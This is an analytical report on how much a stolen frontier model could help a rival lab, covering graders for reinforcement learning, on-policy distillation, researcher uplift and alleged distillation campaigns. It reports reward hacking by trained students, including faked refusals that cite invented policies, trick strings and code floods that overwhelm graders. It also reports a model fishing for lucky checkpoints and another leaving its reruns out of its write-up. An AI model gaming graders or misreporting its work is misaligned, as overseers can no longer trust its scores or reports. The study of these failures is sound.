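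A grader that accepts every right attempt would barely help Birch, because the share of accepted attempts that are right would rise only to 71%. If the grader instead accepted only 2% of wrong attempts, down from 10%, it would accept 16 of them rather than 80, and the share would rise to 92%.

False acceptances matter more as problems get harder. If only 2% of the student's attempts are right, the original grader accepts 18 right ones and 98 wrong ones, so 84% of what training reinforces is wrong. Even with the stricter grader, only 48% of the accepted attempts are right. A grader that is fine for ordinary problems can be nearly useless on the hardest ones. This is the best argument I can make from arithmetic alone for wanting a frontier model as the grader.

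The example treats the grader's mistakes as random. A mistake the grader makes every time it sees a certain phrase is worse, because the student can learn to use that phrase.

### Do better graders make better students?

The clearest evidence that they do comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They measured how often several models agreed with a panel of three frontier models about whether answers to medical and science questions met the criteria in a rubric:

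| Grader | Open weights? | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 92.1% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 82.9% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 61.9% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The team then trained the same student twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the student trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of what it had gained. The student trained with GPT-OSS-120B had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

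But the table also shows that an open model graded almost as well as GPT-5. On questions like these, a rival that stole GPT-5 to use as a grader would have gained half a point to a point of agreement over a model it could download.

Other experiments found little or no benefit from a stronger grader. Zhang and colleagues changed only the grader, using Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three students' scores on difficult requests rose from 68.6 to 71.9, 71.2 and 70.4 respectively, so the smallest grader did slightly better than the others. Sonnet tended to reward longer answers, which more often ran into the length limit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case where graders with 1.7 billion weights produced better students than graders with up to 32 billion. The small graders couldn't apply vague criteria, so the model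 writing the rubrics had to learn to write precise ones.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that the choice of grader mattered. Student models trained with five graders, all applying the same rubrics, scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. No grader was best on every theme, and the top score (0.364) came from a pair of graders. This setup gave more weight to whichever grader was more confident and ignored attempts on which the two strongly disagreed. So a rival without a stolen model can get some of the benefit of a better grader by combining two ordinary ones.

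Reading a grader's internal activity can also get more out of a small model. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used labels from GPT-4o to train a simple classifier that reads the verdict from the grader's internal activity, instead of asking the grader for it. A grader with 1.7 billion weights used this way raised a student's score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an ordinary grader of 8 billion weights, the student reached 0.594 and grading took over ten times as long. Birch could also read a stolen model's internal activity, which paying customers can't do, but in one of the two tests the advantage over asking for a verdict was much smaller for large graders than for small ones.

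These results fit a threshold better than a steady rise. A grader below some level of reliability ruins the training, and extra ability above that level adds little. The threshold presumably rises with the difficulty of the task.

### Students that learn to fool the grader

Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, including answers that score well for bad reasons. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this by measuring the share of a student's newly earned credits, criterion by criterion, that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that did only one of two things the criterion required.

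A better grader can't fix a bad rubric. The panel compared medical answers from the student trained with the stronger grader against the untrained model's answers. It preferred the trained student's answers 86% of the time when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's 78% of the time when it judged overall quality without them. The trained student's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and hardly any penalised errors.

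Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which trick a student would discover first. Some graders accept absurd answers to maths problems, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The team multiplied how often the student produced each trick by how often the grader accepted it. A trick that turns up in 2% of attempts and works 60% of the time succeeds more often than one that turns up in 1% and works 90% of the time. In all 12 of the main runs where a student exploited the grader, the trick with the highest product came first.

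They also found that the more accurate of two related graders was easier to exploit. It graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the other, but it accepted the bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Birch would therefore learn little about a grader's weak spots from its accuracy on ordinary answers.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because GRPO reinforces an accepted attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in its group are accepted. It reinforces a trick more than four times as strongly when the trick is the only accepted attempt in a group of eight as when six of the eight are accepted. The study's students had only 1.5 billion weights, and the tricks almost never occurred naturally, so the team had to plant them in the training data. Larger students may well find subtler tricks on their own.

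A weak model can learn to deceive much stronger graders, so a stolen frontier model may be fooled too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights using a grader that reasoned before giving a mark. The Llama model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note saying that the refusal was appropriate. This fooled both GPT-OSS-120B, which had supplied the grader's training labels, and GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative writing test.

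Developers can patch a trick once they notice it. An agent in the *Gaia2* (2026) experiments learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code until the grader was overwhelmed and accepted them. Adding a style check stopped this. A subtler problem for Birch would be that models tend to favour their own writing, as Lambert notes. If Birch fine-tunes its student on the stolen model's answers and then uses the same model as the grader, the student may get good marks for sounding like the grader.

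### Scoring every word

A single score at the end of an attempt contains very little information. A student that writes 5,000 words of reasoning and gets the wrong answer can't tell which step was to blame. On-policy distillation scores every word instead. The student writes an attempt, the teacher reads it, and the score for each word is

log(teacher's probability for the word ÷ student's probability for the word)

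Suppose the student gives the word "divide" a probability of 50% and writes it, but the teacher would have given it 5%. The score is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes "divide" less likely there. If the student had instead written "subtract", giving it 20% where the teacher would have given it 80%, the score would be about +1.4.

Raising these scores, averaged over the student's own attempts, amounts to minimising a quantity called the reverse KL divergence. At each position in the text it is

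sum over all possible words of: student's probability × log(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

The divergence is zero when the two models give every word the same probability. It is called "reverse" because it is weighted by the student's probabilities. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises the forward version, which is weighted by the teacher's probabilities and penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write. The reverse version mainly penalises the student for producing words to which the teacher gives a low probability, so the student can leave out some of the teacher's options.

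The student also learns to recover from its own mistakes. A teacher's worked solutions rarely contain the student's typical errors, so a student trained only on those solutions gets little practice at continuing after an error.

The formula needs the teacher's probability for a word the student wrote, which the teacher's written answers don't provide. *SODA* (2026) notes that customers of models such as GPT-5 and Claude get only text. One substitute trains another model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and rewards the student for answers that pass as the teacher's. With the weights, Birch can calculate the teacher's probabilities directly.

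Grading by a teacher model can be very efficient. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, trained separate specialist models in maths, following instructions and software engineering, then used them as teachers for one student. The student roughly matched its teacher at following instructions after about 25,000 practice samples, while ordinary reinforcement learning on all three subjects together needed 150,000 to 180,000 to get close. The Chinese company Xiaomi used the method for its model MiMo-V2-Flash, combining the teachers' word-by-word scores with others, such as scores for correct final answers (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). Adding other scores makes sense if the aim is to surpass the teacher, because a student that matched its teacher exactly would learn nothing more from the word-by-word scores.

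Those teachers were all descended from the same model as the student, which is a problem for Birch. When Ma and colleagues replaced the maths teacher with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that was better at maths, distillation lowered the student's score on the 2026 AIME maths contest from 54.5% to 51.6%. The related teacher had raised it from the same starting score to 65.3%. In another version of the method, which used the teacher's 64 most likely words at each position, the score of the student taught by Qwen3-235B fell to 0.4%.

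This is probably because the outsider would have written the solutions differently, so it gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, including good steps. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a stronger teacher can be less useful than a weaker one that reasons more like the student. But a suitable teacher doesn't have to know the answers. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), teachers given extra reinforcement learning improved their students even on problems that the teachers always got wrong.

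A stolen model would be unrelated to any model Birch had trained itself. Fine-tuning Birch's model on the stolen model's solutions first might make the two more similar. They would also need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so Birch would have to adopt the stolen model's tokenizer before pre-training. Alternatively, Birch could build the successor from the stolen weights. The two models would then be closely related, but the successor would keep any hidden traits the stolen model had.

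### Is a frontier model worth having as a grader?

CNAS argues that hard tasks need a highly capable grader, and that Chinese firms use American models for this. It doesn't measure the benefit, but says the effect probably differs a lot between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million.

Lambert doubts the benefit is large. In a reply to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had said that distillation was becoming important during reinforcement learning, Lambert wrote that Chinese labs don't use the strongest models this way. He said that graders are messy, the gain wouldn't be that big, and nobody can afford to run a model like Anthropic's Claude Fable on so many attempts. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and others used Claude in something resembling a reinforcement learning pipeline, but Lambert points out that the number of samples was very small.

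With the weights, Birch pays no price per answer and has no account to lose, though it still needs chips to run the grader. A paying customer could also save money by buying a limited number of grades and training a small grader on them. But Liu, Yu and colleagues found that their small reasoning graders needed to learn from the strong grader's reasoning as well as its grades. Birch could read that reasoning directly. A paying customer couldn't, but could prompt the model to explain its grading, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists as a known method of distillers.

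Birch can retrain a stolen grader to resist tricks that Birch has discovered, and can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. (Zhang and colleagues couldn't compare their students' later scores with the earlier ones, because Anthropic retired the model they had used as a grader and the later scores came from a newer one.) But an open grader has both advantages too, and neither prevents a student from finding a new trick.

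Whether the gain is small depends on the task. For medical and science questions that fit on a page, Lambert is probably right, because good open graders already exist. The experiments here provide little evidence about jobs the size of CNAS's codebase conversion, where correct attempts are rare and a weak grader would mostly reinforce wrong ones. If a stolen model helps much as a grader, it probably does so on long tasks like that, and only for a rival whose fallback model can't tell good attempts from bad ones.

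## How much do frontier models speed up AI engineers and researchers?

Besides making training data and grading, a stolen model could, within days of the theft, do some of the engineering and experiments needed to build its successor. Researcher uplift, the usual measure of this help, is how many times as much a researcher produces with AI as without it.

### What models do inside AI labs

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most of the people he meets at frontier labs now write all their code through AI systems, and that they increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too. But coding is only part of the job. Epoch AI, a research group, listed more than sixty tasks that go into AI research at a frontier company.

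MiniMax says that M2.7, a model it released in March, handles 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning team's workflow (CnTechPost, *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities*, 2026). In the workflow MiniMax describes, a researcher discusses an idea with an agent, a model that can use software tools and work through a long job on its own. The agent then reviews the literature, prepares data, launches the experiment, reads the logs, fixes bugs and analyses the results. The researcher steps in only for important decisions.

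If that share took the researchers no time and they did the rest at their old speed, they could run 1.4 to 2 times as many experiments (1 ÷ 0.7 and 1 ÷ 0.5). MiniMax doesn't say how much time the model saved, or compare the team with one working without it.

MiniMax makes a more modest claim than CNAS's summary suggests. It calls M2.7 "our first model" to take a deep part in its own evolution, not the first anywhere. In one of MiniMax's main examples, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds, without human help, improving a coding model's harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. M2.7 found better settings for the randomness of the model's word choices, wrote more specific instructions, and added a check for when the model was stuck in a loop. The coding model's score on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30% without further training.

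OpenAI made a similar claim in July, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this.

### Trials and surveys

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had 16 experienced open-source developers work on tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2026), but the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

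METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

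The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. In the raw results, tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could have slowed the developers slightly. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of its size.

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways about the value of their work, and the median answers were that AI made it between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

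The two answers differ because AI also changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but without AI they would not have built it at all. The gain in value is therefore smaller than the gain in speed, and value is closer to what matters for building a successor.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the early-2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts.

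In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and the task has an unusually clear measure of success. But unlike the earlier trials, which compared AI with no AI, it compared a better model with a worse one, which is closer to comparing a stolen model with a fallback.

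### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the real gain. Kwa started with a standard formula from economics, known as the Cobb-Douglas function:

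research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and other work includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa sets β at 0.5, which was about the median guess among the people Kwa asked. With that value, doubling both code and other work doubles research output, but doubling the code alone raises it by only 41%. Eight times as much code is three doublings, so if the amount of other work stays the same, uplift is

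8^0.5 = 1.41 × 1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2.83

The uplift estimate depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding. Uplift would be about 1.9 if that share had been 30%, and about 4.3 if it had been 70%.

Extra code may be of little use unless the other parts of research speed up too. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, warn that even a hundredfold speed-up of some parts of research might barely speed up the whole, because the slowest part would limit overall progress. If each hour of coding needed an hour of other work, even instant coding could only double a researcher's output.

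Kwa's reply is that in such a world the amount of code could also only have doubled, yet it rose eightfold. Kwa then varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and calculated for each case how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code:

| Can code replace other work? | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
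| Hardly | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (the formula above) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is similar in all three cases. In the first, coding has become so fast that researchers have much more time for other work. In the last, coding is only 4.2 times as fast, but researchers spend almost all their time coding.

But this works only if researchers write code because it's worth writing, and Kwa gives several reasons to doubt this. One is that models may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is 4.4 times rather than 8. In a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, this correction lowers the estimated uplift from 2.33–2.66 to 1.84–2.08.

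Researchers may also write a lot of code they hardly need. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and an entire statistical analysis redone for one sanity check. People may spend more time coding than they should because it has become more fun.

The calculation may also underestimate uplift, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made people 1.3 times as productive at everything else, uplift would be 3.22 instead of 2.83. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

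### From faster researchers to faster progress

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress was "well short of" a lasting doubling. It also reported a poll in which the median employee claimed to be 4 times as productive with AI. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless "productive" is defined quite loosely.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about the poll, not even what it asked. Greenblatt suggests a strict definition, under which AI makes a company's staff 4 times as productive if the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose all of it and have everyone do everything, including meetings, 4 times as fast. By that definition, Greenblatt's best guess was only about 1.55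 times, with low confidence.

Asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI could give a much higher number, since that work includes all the dashboards. METR (2026) similarly criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and question framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk.

Part of the gap between the poll and the statement about overall progress is that people are only one input to research. Experiments also need chips, and faster researchers don't make the chips faster. Greenblatt uses this rough formula:

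research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

With the same chips as before, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and Greenblatt's uplift of 1.55 makes it only 1.27 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the first exponent. Over that range, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast, so Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement.

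Anthropic had also said that doubling its overall progress would take around ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift is the 4x from the poll, doubling progress would take a 40x uplift. Greenblatt estimates that it would take only about 5x, even after allowing for the third or so of AI progress that comes from larger training runs rather than research.

The phrase "well short of" was out of date by the autumn. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible.

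METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff at Anthropic. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

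METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of this acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On the simplest reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's uplift, but the two figures have different baselines. METR's comparison period already included a lot of AI help, so the gain over no AI at all would be larger.

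The result also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Still, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling plausibly due to AI. Anthropic itself told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

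### Choosing the next experiment

Most of the gains so far are probably in engineering. Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was concentrated there rather than in research judgement. For a company like Birch, with limited chips, judgement may matter more, because a badly chosen experiment wastes days of computing however quickly someone wrote the code.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of judgement. It set eight research tasks, in areas such as choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning a model, and gave each participant 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Participants could only describe experiments in words. A separate coding agent, always the same model, wrote the code, ran each experiment and reported the results. Participants therefore differed only in which experiments they chose and what they concluded from them.

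The team recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task without using AI to design experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needs 10 hours of chip time to reach a score the expert reached in 20 has a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

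Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, so newer models reach a good answer much sooner than older ones. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

Each task also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of the tasks, so models had to invent their own measure of progress, as researchers often do. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier on those four fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The lower figure probably understates the model's ability, because the experts it was compared with had the score. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

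Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so the best human participants began by measuring how much the results varied and later ignored smaller gains. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

TasteVal doesn't test another part of judgement, choosing which problem to work on. In a separate Anthropic test, TASTE, a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

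### Why good experimenters can still fail to invent anything

TasteVal used Opus 4.8 to do the coding and also tested it at choosing experiments. Its compute multiplier was 0.84, so it was nearly as efficient as the best expert. The same model failed when Kirgis and colleagues gave it a much more open-ended job.

In one test, two AI agents each took on the central question of a different unpublished research paper, with six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading AI conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in almost all the same ways.

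The agents did all of the engineering without help and proposed ideas very similar to the human authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, took the poor results as proof that the ideas were wrong, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of their budget for models. When other AI systems reviewed their work and pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

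There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a more objective score. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a better post-training method and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time. The target was a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it.

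Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and seems to have relied on existing techniques. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up.

Choosing experiments well is easier when each one gives a useful answer. Suppose Birch wants its training to use less chip time. A model can try a published method, change one setting, measure the time, and keep whatever helps. If it has read most of the literature and can guess which changes are likely to work, it will need few attempts. A new method is harder to judge this way, because it often starts out worse than a well-tuned old one and may need several changes before it is any better. Until then,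 the measured time gives no reason to continue, so somebody has to decide whether the idea is worth more work.

TasteVal mostly rewards the first kind of work. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions, and none had a main component that was new to the literature. Most of the efficient runs combined published techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% were combinations, 20% used standard recipes and 8% modified an existing technique. Nobody needed an invention to do well, so the result doesn't show that people would have been more inventive in 40 hours of chip time.

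Birch may not need many inventions either. It is behind the frontier, so it could make a lot of progress by combining published methods. But it can't look up the unpublished methods that the stolen model's developer used. Epoch AI's test is fairly similar to trying to rediscover one of these, and the 15% result is not encouraging.

Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. A stolen model may therefore need help even to reproduce a technique that Birch has read about.

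### What would carry over to a rival

No public study has measured how much a stolen model speeds up anyone. Nearly all the figures above compare a lab using its own models with the same lab using no AI or older AI, but Birch's gain depends on how much better the stolen model is than Birch's fallback.

METR's pilot comes closest. If Birch stole Fable 5, and could otherwise use only something as good as Opus 4.6, the theft would give Birch a speed-up of about 1.8 times on a task like the pilot's. Anthropic's code figures give a similar number. In late 2025, when Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they were merging 2.5 times as much code as before. By the second quarter of 2026, they were merging 8 times as much. Kwa's formula turns these into uplifts of 1.58 and 2.83, and the second is 1.79 times the first. The close agreement is partly luck, since the pilot's figure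 is about hours spent on a single task and Anthropic's is about a whole company's output. But comparing the two periods removes some of the wordiness problem, because Kwa thinks the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones.

Many rivals would by now have a fallback better than Opus 4.6. Open models were already close to Opus 4.6 on small tasks in March. MiniMax reports that M2.7 won medals in 66.6% of its attempts at 22 machine-learning competitions, compared with 75.7% for Opus 4.6. Paid access would narrow the gap further.

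On TasteVal's recent trend, a fallback three months behind the stolen model would need about twice as much chip time to reach the same result. Given the full 40 hours, though, the stolen model's final result would be only about 15% better than the fallback's. Birch could make up part of the difference by letting the fallback think for longer between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn did this with Opus 5.0, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, by a rough estimate, and did about as well as Opus 5.5. Each run cost 42% more than one with Opus 5.5.

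Some of the benefit a developer gets from its own model comes from things other than the weights. MiniMax got its 30% improvement from the harness alone. Birch would have to connect the stolen model to its own codebase, data and chips, and the harness it already uses for the fallback model may work poorly with the stolen one. A strong model can help build its own harness, as M2.7 did, so this may set Birch back by weeks rather than permanently. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 4.8 did about as well in a quite different setup where it wrote its own code (0.80, against 0.84).

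Engineers' experience with AI also affects how much it speeds them up. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial to developers' inexperience with AI, and people in METR's survey who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains. By late 2026, Birch's engineers would have had plenty of practice with other models. But they wouldn't know the stolen model's weaknesses, such as when it exaggerates its results, so they would have to check its work carefully until they did. Owen and Bye think AI loses much of its value for research if a person has to check everything.

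Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public can't tell whether that information concerns how to use the models or something else, such as training methods. If it includes good ways of organising research around AI, a thief who took only the weights would have to work them out alone.

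Refusals can also hinder research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to do one of TasteVal's eight tasks, though Birch could train a stolen model not to refuse.

A better estimate would need a trial inside a company that doesn't make its own frontier model. Its researchers would do their normal work for several months, some with a leading model and some with the best open one, and the company would compare what each group achieved. METR's pilot shows that people will accept being assigned a model at random, at least for eight hours, but not whether a 1.8-fold advantage on one script would hold in a months-long project, where researchers also wait for chips and spend time on ideas that fail.

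## What do campaigns to train on rivals' outputs show?

Nobody has published such a trial. But according to American companies and officials, several Chinese AI companies have been using American frontier models to help build their own since late 2024. They do this without the weights, by sending requests to models such as Claude and GPT, often through accounts they aren't entitled to use, and training on the answers.

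Training on a rival's outputs is the closest real case to what Birch would do with a stolen model. Birch might well do this without a stolen model, so it is also part of the fallback. If outputs alone help a lot, a frontier model must be useful for building successors, but having its weights would add less.

### The accusations

In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic publicly accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek wanted its reasoning, and also had Claude grade answers against rubrics.

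Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected the new model to be a better teacher, although the strongest model often wasn't the best teacher in experiments by Guha and colleagues.

Later counts are much larger. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In September, Anthropic accused seven companies, and the table gives its counts for five of them. The Alibaba count is from a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, and the other four are from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence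 report September 2026* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. (Alibaba's count probably includes some of the exchanges from the June letter, since the periods overlap.)

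Besides copying Claude's answers, the companies between them allegedly used it for all three of the jobs that Birch would give a stolen model: making data, grading and engineering. Zhipu is accused of having Claude clean up reasoning that the company had already collected, score and filter training data, judge the outputs of Zhipu's own models, and write practice tasks with solutions and tests. Most of Zhipu's exchanges with Claude were for the cleaning. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude and had it reconstruct the software environments they had been working in. SenseTime, another of the seven, is accused of having Claude write the code for its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor the training runs.

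Almost all of this comes from the accuser, Anthropic. It says it used technical data about the accounts to trace the February campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't check that data. In the same post, it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for controls on chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. Other American developers have made similar complaints, though. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs, and Google reported attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini.

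The companies have said little. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June, and neither it nor DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai immediately responded to the Associated Press in September (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but added that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). That second point is more a defence of the practice than a denial of it. Anthropic acknowledges that American labs routinely distil their own models, but it objects to companies distilling the models of a competitor that forbids it.

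### The American agencies' advisory

The US government backed the accusations on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA (the agency responsible for defending civilian computer networks) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory covers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies also allege that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for its ordinary software work.

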